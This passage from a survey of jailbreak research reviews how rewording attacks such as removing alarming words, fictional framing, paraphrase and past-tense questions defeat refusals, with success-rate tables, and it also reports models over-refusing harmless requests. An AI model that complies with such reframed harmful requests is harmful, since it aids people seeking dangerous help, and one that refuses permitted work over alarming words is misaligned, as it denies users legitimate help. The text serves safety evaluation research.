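| Harmful, alarming words | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, neutral words | Complies | Refuses |
| Harmless, alarming words | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless, neutral words | Complies | Complies |

The two models differ only in the middle rows, so a benchmark made up of requests from the first row can't tell them apart.

### Benchmarks full of alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of requests with alarming wording. They often include words and phrases such as "steal" and "without getting caught," which someone hiding a bad purpose would be unlikely to write. Many of the requests also nearly repeat each other. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, and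 more than 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for math problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so a good score partly counts the same success several times.

Golchin and Wetter removed the near-duplicates and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each remaining request without alarming language while keeping its purpose. The rewriting replaced words that have negative associations. It also moved the request from the real world to an invented setting, such as a game. They tried one rewritten version of each request on ten models:

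| Benchmark | Requests | Average success, original | Average success, reworded | Range across models, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 79.7% to 95.7% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 70.5% to 89.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 74.0% to 96.5% |

The models came from several developers and ranged from the small Qwen2.5 7B to Gemini 3 Pro, and compliance rose substantially for all of them. GPT-4o, for example, complied with none of the original AdvBench requests but 81% of the reworded ones. Golchin and Wetter also revised the failed versions repeatedly, which raised the success rates further, but this is in effect a search against the model, so it is weaker evidence about cues.

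### What changed besides the words

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language, not harmful intent, accounts for most refusals. But the rewrites also add an invented setting, which may reduce refusals by itself. The sample rewrites that guided GPT-5.1 are also much longer than the originals, and at least one gives the request a protective purpose that the original lacked. Adding that purpose changes the request, even if someone could misuse the answer in the same way.

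The researchers checked whether the harm survived the rewording. Their automated judge received a description of the original intent and had to rate a reply as safer if it no longer served that intent. The judge also rated whether the details would be usable in the real world, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply was both unsafe and practical. On average, at least 98% of the unsafe replies also passed the practicality rating. Three human experts then rated 100 replies, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94% of the time. Most replies fell into the same category, however, which made high agreement easier to reach. Pairs of experts agreed with each other only 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, so it was often unclear even to people whether a reply was harmful. StrongREJECT provided another check, since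 the researchers had not used it to design the rewriting.

The experiment also lacks a version that keeps the alarming words but moves the request into an invented setting, and one that removes the words but keeps the real-world setting. Without these controls, we can't tell how much each change contributed. Nor does the experiment include a plain paraphrase, which would show how often models comply after rewording alone. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so it may have tended to find the original intent in its own rewrites.

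Even a perfect judge would not settle whether the model should have refused the reworded request. The model received only the rewritten text, without the information about the original intent that the judge had. If a careful person would find nothing wrong with that text, answering it may be reasonable. In *XSTest*, a test of whether models refuse too much, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) treat questions about building a weapon or stealing a car in a computer game as harmless questions that a good model should answer. They also acknowledge that developers may want to refuse some requests with fictional settings, because otherwise anyone could get harmful instructions by saying they were for a game or a novel.

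Whether a model is wrong to answer a reworded request depends on the kind of harm. Some information is dangerous whatever the person's stated reason for wanting it, and a model that provides it because the request mentions a game has made a mistake. Other requests, such as one for a persuasive message, are harmful mainly because of what the person plans to do, and hiding the plan removes the model's main reason to refuse. Golchin and Wetter's averages cover both kinds, so their results are strong evidence that refusal often fails when a request hides its purpose, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on particular words.

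### Changing less of the request

*Which Words a Model Fears* reports a narrower test on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers took harmful requests that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. They chose the word by its effect on the activations of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and gave all eight models the same rewritten requests, so the test involved no search on the other seven.

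Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing one word can therefore matter a good deal, but most refusals remained. The measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the requests that were no longer refused still did not get harmful help. For a quarter of the requests, the researchers found no suitable synonym, because a word like "bomb" both signals the harm and names it. Any test of this kind has this limit, because in the most explicit harmful requests the alarming word often can't be replaced without changing the meaning. Language models, rather than people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

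Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared all four kinds of request in the table at the start of this section, using existing requests instead of rewritten ones. Using a list of trigger words fixed in advance, Kwon divided AdvBench into requests with and without them. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of both groups. Because this could hide a small effect, Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. The words seemed to matter more among harmless requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of those that sounded alarming and 8% of ordinary ones, but the two groups came from different datasets, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

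This is evidence against the idea that models refuse only because of a few alarming words. But both models are very small, and the two groups of AdvBench requests differ in more than their trigger words. The models may also have seen AdvBench, or similar requests, during training.

Kwon's experiment and Golchin and Wetter's removed different amounts of information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. An AdvBench request can contain none of the listed words and still state a harmful purpose plainly, whereas Golchin and Wetter's rewriting was meant to leave the purpose for the reader to infer. Both results make sense if models respond to open signs of a harmful purpose, including individual words, whole phrases and the way they fit together. Responding to these signs is better than relying on a list of forbidden words, but it is still a shortcut if it fails on requests whose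 purpose a careful reader could easily work out.

### Ordinary paraphrases

A model that relied on the exact wording of its training examples should often fail when someone rephrases a request. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues tested this in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), using 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. For each request, they generated about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions that contained details from possible answers. They did not ask for jailbreaks or use the target models' replies to improve the questions.

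At least one related question got a harmful reply for 82% of the requests to GPT-4 and 93% of those to GPT-3.5. At least one plain paraphrase did so for 41% and 66%. These rates depend on the number of attempts, so they are weaker evidence of reliance on wording than they appear. On GPT-4o, at least one paraphrase worked for 67% of the requests, but on average only 22 out of 1,000 paraphrases did, compared with 36 out of 1,000 related questions. The low average for paraphrases suggests that GPT-4o's refusals generalize well to ordinary rewording.

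A third of the requests had no successful paraphrase among their 1,000, while 6% had at least 100. If every paraphrase had the same 2.2% chance of success, almost every request would have had at least one success. GPT-4o seems to have refused some requests reliably and to have been close to complying with others. When the researchers asked each original question 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, at least one attempt succeeded for only 3% of the questions, so the rewording mattered, not just the repetition. But even a model with a good rule and a few weak spots could fail a test with 1,000 versions of each request.

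The related questions can drift from the original request. On GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded less often when the questions were more similar to the original. This could mean that safety training works only on requests very similar to its examples, or that the less similar questions were less clearly harmful. The judge compared each reply with the new question rather than the original request, so its verdicts can't show which explanation is right.

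### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a single change that works far more reliably. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn the 100 JailbreakBench requests into questions about how people did such things in the past, and made up to 20 attempts per request. They also tried questions about the future. GPT-4 judged the replies:

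| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A stricter judge lowered GPT-4o's past-tense success rate from 88% to 65%, but the increase was still large. The number of attempts doesn't explain the increase either, since a single past-tense question succeeded on 57% of the requests. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiment, which started from the same 100 requests, the average paraphrase succeeded only about 2% of the time on the same model. GPT-4o's refusals therefore carried over to most changes of wording but not to the past tense. The two studies used different judges and settings, but these are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

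This is the kind of failure we would expect from a shortcut, because anyone can write a question in the past tense without consulting the model. The models seem to have refused partly because a request was worded as a present need for instructions, and Wei and colleagues would call this failure mismatched generalization. Alarming words are not the shortcut here, since a past-tense question usually keeps them. The rewording succeeded less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these categories contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to cause a refusal.

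Rewording requests in the past tense also exploits a different weakness than optimized suffixes do. R2D2, a model trained against such suffixes, gave harmful replies to 98% of the past-tense requests, compared with 23% of direct requests. Suffixes optimized on another model worked on only 1% of the requests to GPT-4o.

Changing the tense may also change the harm. Questions about the past are often about history, and XSTest lists questions about historical events among those a model should answer. The future tense had a weaker effect, which suggests that the models treated questions about the past as more innocent and that unfamiliar grammar was not the only cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also consider another explanation, that safety training may have contained more harmful requests about the future. In successful attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, summaries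 of the reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful but then treated it as historical. In those cases, the models detected the possible harm but overestimated how much the historical wording reduced it. Many of their replies were also less specific and less useful to an attacker than the success rate suggests.

To see whether training could stop the past-tense attack, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. With 2%, it fell to 24%. Training on counterexamples had similarly corrected the reliance on word overlap in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. But the model trained with 5% refusals also refused 22% of borderline harmless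 requests, up from 3%, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse. A model could also resist the attack by treating the past tense itself as a warning sign, so it would be useful to test it on harmless questions about the past.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) adapted the attack to multimodal models. Golchin and Wetter's results suggest that newer language models remain vulnerable to rewording in general, although their method changes much more than the tense of a request.

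### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest covers the other informative row of the table. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones in vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful questions, most of which differ from a harmless one by only a few words. People labeled all the replies. Llama 2 70B, given its developers' original safety instructions, completely refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 completely refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Both models refused almost all of the harmful questions.

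Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to "lexical overfitting," or excessive sensitivity to certain words. They suggest that words like "killing" probably appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training. Two of their observations complicate this explanation. First, removing the safety instructions lowered Llama 2's complete refusals from 38% to 14% without changing its weights, so its sensitivity to words depended on the instructions as well as on training. Second, Llama 2 mostly recognized when a question was about a game or another safe context but refused anyway, giving the alarming word more weight than the evidence that the question was harmless.

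Later tests identify more precisely which words trigger refusals. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a set of 580 questions in which the words likely to trigger a refusal are marked, and a companion set of longer conversations. *Which Words a Model Fears* changed individual words in harmless requests that a model had refused. Replacing one chosen word with a synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models. Replacing a word that had little effect on the models' activations changed refusals by at most 2 points, which rules out the explanation that any small edit would have worked.

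The researchers also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. But the models may have interpreted the extra word as part of the request. When the researchers added especially alarming words to harmless requests, the models discussed the word as something the user had asked about in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. A model that refuses for this reason has misread the request, which is different from reacting to a word it recognizes as irrelevant.

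A small amount of safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with a particular word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained several versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, the replies to about 51 requests containing one keyword, such as "kill" or "steal," included an explicit refusal, while the other replies only explained the problem with the request. Each version then complied less often with harmless requests that contained its keyword, but behaved largely the same on other requests. This result doesn't show how often commercial safety training creates such associations.

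These errors also affect people with legitimate needs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines refusals of requests from people who defend computer networks, and presents rewording as causal evidence that offensive-security terms lead to refusals. One of its examples supports this less clearly, because the model refused a request about training for a security competition but answered a version that kept the technical terms and changed mainly how the user described the purpose. The description of the purpose can therefore affect refusal too.

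Wrong refusals of harmless requests show that alarming words can be enough to cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary. A cautious model could refuse whenever it detected either alarming words or actual harm. Such a model would fail XSTest but still refuse harmful requests that had been reworded. Tests of harmful requests therefore matter more for jailbreaks, and their results are mixed. Individual words contribute to refusal. Most paraphrases do not prevent it, but larger changes to how a request presents its purpose often do.

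### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers can infer which features a model uses from its replies to reworded requests. They can also look for shortcuts directly, by checking which features stop being useful when the data comes from a different source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes.

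Researchers usually test such classifiers on new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier tested this way scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then left one dataset out of training, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for each dataset. The figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Performance also varied between datasets. At a standard threshold, the Llama classifier detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when Fomin left each dataset out of training.

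One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognizes the formatting of a collection of office emails, for example, can label them all harmless without using the meaning of the text. The datasets were easy to tell apart, since another classifier could identify which one a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Let $w_j^{(-i)}$ be its weight when dataset $i$ is left out of training. The feature's retention is

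$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature that is useful across all the datasets should keep about the same weight whichever one is left out, giving a retention near 1. If a feature's weight is 2 in the full classifier but only 0.3 without one dataset, its retention is 0.15, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as dataset shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 44% on Gemma 3 27B. These results depend heavily on the cutoff, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 14% to 56%.

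Six of the 14 shortcuts would have been hard to spot by other means because, like good features, they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. However, they lost their value when a particular dataset was missing.

Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the classifier's performance on left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Finding that a classifier relies on a shortcut is not enough to explain its failure, since it may perform about as badly without the shortcut. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data also failed to close the gap.

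Fomin's experiment tested classifiers that read a language model's activations, not whether the model itself would refuse. To test refusal the same way, one would repeat safety training, leaving out one source of harmful requests each time, and measure how often the model refused requests from that source.

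## What an attack success rate shows about the learned policy

People outside the companies that build large models usually have to work from an attack success rate, because they can't repeat safety training with part of the data left out. How much the rate reveals about a model's rule for refusing depends on how many attempts the attacker was allowed, what counted as a success, and how hard the attacker had to work.

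### Many attempts at the same request

The simplest way to raise a success rate is to try again. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes random changes to a request, submits each version, and succeeds if any reply is harmful. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=0.001$, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A model that gives a safe reply 99.9% of the time would therefore usually fail a test that requires all 1,000 replies to be safe.

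Real requests differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed, and this changes the shape of the curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed best-of-N attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the average over all the requests improved much more slowly for most of the models, following a power law:

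$$-\log(\text{success rate after }k\text{ attempts})\approx ak^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that still resist. Suppose the single-attempt chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

So the attack still fails on 10% of the requests after 9 attempts, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts because the easy requests succeed early and the rest have smaller and smaller chances of success. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of the single-attempt success chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The results for Llama 3 8B are consistent with this. The attack broke every request within the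 allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

The exponent therefore describes how resistance varies across a set of requests. The exponent in many-shot prompting means something different, because each added example changes the model's behavior, whereas repeated attempts give the same model more chances to fail.

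#### A changing exponent

If the spread of success chances determines how the success rate rises with more attempts, a small test can predict the result of a large one. Feng, Liu, Yang and coauthors (2026) used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.25 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that a model that looks robust after one attempt can look much less robust after many.

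Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. Biroli's model borrows from the physics of particles that escape over a barrier. Each request $b$ has a fixed barrier $\alpha_b$, and each random variation $a$ adds a barrier $\eta_{b,a}$ of its own. The probability of a harmful reply is

$$p_{b,a}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Five numbers describe a language model's behavior under this attack: the average and spread of each kind of barrier, and the correlation between them.

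Biroli fitted results from up to 100 variations per request and predicted the results for 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predicted share of requests that the model still resisted was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and nearly 2 for the other. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two variations to above 2 at a few hundred, so no single exponent summarizes how well a model resists. Other researchers had reported that improvement changes from a power law to an exponential when the number of attempts is very large. Biroli attributes this to the size of the benchmark, since the curve eventually depends only on the benchmark's hardest request.

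The two barriers also show how models with similar attack success rates can have different weaknesses. Biroli's fitted averages imply that a typical variation succeeds on a typical request about 5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, and that even the most favorable variation succeeds only about 7% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 0.4% and 63%. Averaged over variations, the two models look about equally vulnerable, partly because Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations to give similar rates. But an attack on Llama works by hitting a rare favorable input, as expected from adversarial vulnerability, while an attack on Gemma depends more on the random sampling of the model's response. Neither result is evidence that the models rely on a surface cue, because most of the variations were random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt.

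### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would fare. Defining that quantity requires a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests, and conditions such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful:

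- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying quantities must be comparable. Nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.
- **Measurement validity.** The experiment must actually measure those quantities, which requires suitable requests and an accurate judge.

In a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an attack that varied the model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, and optimized suffixes had a rate of 31%. These rates aren't comparable, because the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 replies to each request and the 31% came from a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

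Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all sampling settings. More random sampling lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which matters a great deal when one success in many attempts is enough. With very random sampling, 50 replies to each unchanged request gave a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods allowed about as many attempts, and the best method reached 88% on that model while most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of a jailbreak's apparent strength can come from the number of attempts alone.

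#### The same requests, asked a hundred times

In a later experiment with a more ordinary setting, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). The model complied with none of the requests when it gave one reply to each, but with 100 replies, a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was found at least one success for 50% of them. An informal check by hand found about 42%.

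Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but doesn't reliably prevent them. They present this as a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified. Even if they are right, this reveals little about how the model recognizes harm. If every request had a 0.7% chance of getting a harmful reply each time, the success rate after 100 replies would be 50%. A model with an excellent rule for recognizing harm could fail that often if its output were slightly random, and so could a model that refuses in response to alarming words, because the request's wording is the same each time. Refusal depends on the first few words of a reply, so one possible cause is that random sampling occasionally picks an opening that isn't a refusal and the model continues from it.

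The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting requests succeeded on 64% of them, twice as many as a fictional-scene attack. They then allowed the fictional-scene attack five replies instead of one and reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The fictional scene then succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting on 16%. A reader of only the original results might have concluded that this model was especially sensitive to wording.

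*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that, for two families of attack, the best single configuration fails on some requests where other configurations succeed. It proposes reporting how the success rate varies across configurations and how many requests succeed under at least one of them. The variation is more useful for judging what a model learned, because a weakness that appears under nearly every configuration is more likely to be a systematic gap in the model's rule, while one that appears under a single configuration may be an isolated fault.

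#### Noise in the estimate

Small benchmarks add sampling error. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%. Many jailbreak studies use 100 requests or fewer.

Technical details can matter as much as the sample. Beyer and colleagues ran the standard suffix search against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat template, filter for unusable tokens, and numerical precision for the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%. None of these changes involved retraining the model, so a ten-point gap between two models may have nothing to do with what they learned.

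### Requests and judges that inflate the rate

A success rate also depends on whether the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, of which between 31% and 52% succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. The set included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that answering one of its ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% on these ten requests as a failure to enforce the policy. A model that answers such questions may be applying the intended rule correctly.

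Errors by the judge can create differences between models that don't exist. Let $r$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $q$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

$$tr+q(1-r)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can be equally accurate on two models but report different attack success rates for them. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. On one model, it recognizes 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a rate of 60%. On the other, it recognizes 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports 46%. Such differences can arise in practice because models decline requests in different ways. In an earlier study, two judges often mistook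 a kind of safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but they rarely made that error with other models.

Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the success rate most when real successes are rare or the attacker has many attempts. If a judge randomly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 harmless replies to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A model that actually gives harmful replies 1% of the time would have the same chance of at least one real success, so the success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish judge errors from model failures.

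#### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks against three small open models. One judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third was a language model that followed written criteria for a specific and convincing answer. These are average success rates for five of the attacks:

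| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Optimized suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scene | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to two judges and the least successful according to the third. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The refusal-phrase judge's results would strongly suggest that refusal fails to carry over to other languages, but under the written criteria there is hardly any failure to explain. The judges also differ in more than strictness, since the trained classifier rejected every fictional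 scene but accepted most of the translations.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. In an extreme case, Biroli's experiment, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who reviewed a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts found that 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Biroli's formula fit the data from both judges well, so a good fit doesn't show that the judge was measuring real harm. The contrast between Gemma and Llama also relies on the first judge, whose flags were usually wrong.

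Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had labeled. The best judge, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. It counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. The study that introduced this judge also created one of the two sets, but the judge outperformed the other five on both.

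Mu's results also show how errors can cancel. People labeled 73 of 330 replies without explicit refusals as successes. On the same replies, a widely used judge had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%. These figures imply that it reported about 85 successes, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real ones. The attack success rate calculated from its verdicts would be nearly right. But a researcher who used those verdicts to study what happens inside a model during a successful attack would be studying the wrong replies more than a third of the time.

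### Attacker effort

Two attacks with the same success rate may need very different amounts of computing power. Beyer and colleagues note that the standard suffix search, with its usual settings, runs the target model about 256,000 times for each request. An automated rewriting attack might make 60 attempts. If each text is 500 tokens long, that takes about 60,000 runs of the target and attacking models combined. Generating a single 500-token reply takes 500 runs, so a plain rewording that works the first time needs about one five-hundredth of the computing power of a suffix search.

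Defenders need to know how much computing power an attack uses because that determines who can carry it out and affects how to interpret the result. A search that tries hundreds of thousands of inputs can find weak spots in a very good system, as searches against image classifiers and KataGo did. But if a single ordinary rewording succeeds, the weak spot can't be rare. Plotting success against computing power would therefore be more informative than reporting a rate at one arbitrary point. Counting only the target's replies can understate the computing power used, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because an attack may also use other models to write and judge its prompts.

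*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind for recent commercial models. One of its attacks revises a prompt step by step. Of this attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, as did 364 of its 670 successes against Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 did not revise the prompt. The study concludes that a small, well-chosen reframing accounts for most of the risk and that further search adds little.

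That is more consistent with a gap in what the models learned than with a rare flaw that only a long search can find. But part of the pattern is expected, because the first step is the only one that all requests go through and would produce the most successes even if every step had the same chance of success. If requests also differ in difficulty, the easy ones drop out early and the success rate at later steps falls, just as in repeated sampling. Later steps may also succeed less often because the attack learns little from its failures. The results do show that these attacks seldom needed a long search, which would have been hard to see from a success rate alone.

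### The argument that jailbreaks reveal narrow proxies

A 2026 forum essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draws a much broader conclusion from successful attacks. It argues that they show a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended. "Inner misalignment" means that a model behaves well in training but has learned a different objective, which makes it behave badly when conditions change. "Alignment by default" is the hopeful view that capable models will naturally adopt human values because their training text is full of those values.

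The essay considers only plainly harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. It argues that the model knows people would disapprove of an answer, and that training did not reward such answers. Companies also have strong reasons to stop jailbreaks. If alignment by default worked anywhere, it should work for a rule as simple and common as not helping people cause serious harm. Yet models have complied when users changed the tense, encoded the request, translated it, or added hundreds of invented examples. The essay infers that models probably understood the rule but learned narrow proxies for it, which produce refusals only on inputs like those in training.

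Restricting the argument to clear cases avoids the problem of borderline requests, but the attacks on the list have different causes. Past-tense questions are good evidence of a narrow rule, because they work without a search and most other rewordings don't. Many-shot prompts are better explained by a general ability that outweighs refusal. Translation seems to work far less often than early counts suggested, at least on the small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The essay also cites as evidence that new jailbreaks keep appearing after developers fix old ones. The same thing happened with defended image classifiers and KataGo, so we would expect it of a competent system with adversarial weaknesses too.

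The essay rejects this alternative in a footnote, arguing that adversarial fragility does not explain why a model would recognize the rule and then break it. Research on optimized suffixes suggests that fragility can explain this, since a suffix seems able to stop a model from acting on harm it has recognized. If a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, that also counts against one form of the proxy argument, because the model isn't relying only on surface cues to detect harm. Recognition may instead lead to refusal only in a narrow set of situations. However, the evidence that models recognize harm during a jailbreak is mixed, because the usual measurements of their internal states partly reflect wording.

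#### Personas, deception and cost

One reply to the essay questions whether a language model has a single objective. On this view, the model can simulate many characters, and each may or may not be aligned. A jailbreak that makes the model play a character without rules replaces the well-behaved assistant and doesn't reveal the assistant's real values. The essay's author answers that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that if alignment were easy, developers should be able to train an assistant that stays in character under realistic attacks. This is a sound point about safety, but it concedes that a persona jailbreak is weaker evidence about what the assistant learned.

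Other commenters argue that someone who is fooled isn't necessarily misaligned. Some jailbreaks tell a story in which helping would be right if the story were true. A model that falls for one is gullible, but the attacker's need to supply a moral reason suggests that moral reasons influence the model. A critic points out that unreadable strings offer no such reason, and that we would blame a person who was talked into murder while knowing it was wrong. The argument and the criticism are both fair, but they apply to different attacks. OpenAI's o1 models made something like an error of judgment about the situation when they accepted a past-tense question as historical, whereas an optimized suffix contains nothing that could persuade anyone.

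A carefully tuned jailbreak often becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it, so the tactic a reader can see in it can't be the only reason it works. If this is generally true, many jailbreaks that look like clever arguments succeed partly because a search found wording that happened to work, which makes them weaker evidence about the model's values.

Commenters also debated whether jailbreaks are inevitable. After rereading the paper by Wolf and colleagues, one commenter withdrew the claim that its theorem proves a suitable prompt can make any possible behavior almost certain. Another objected that the existence of a harmful input doesn't make defense hopeless. A password is an input that opens a locked system, and the system is secure as long as finding the password takes too much work. This is another reason to measure the attacker's effort, and it means a policy can be good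 even if some harmful inputs remain.

#### Jailbreaks as a form of control

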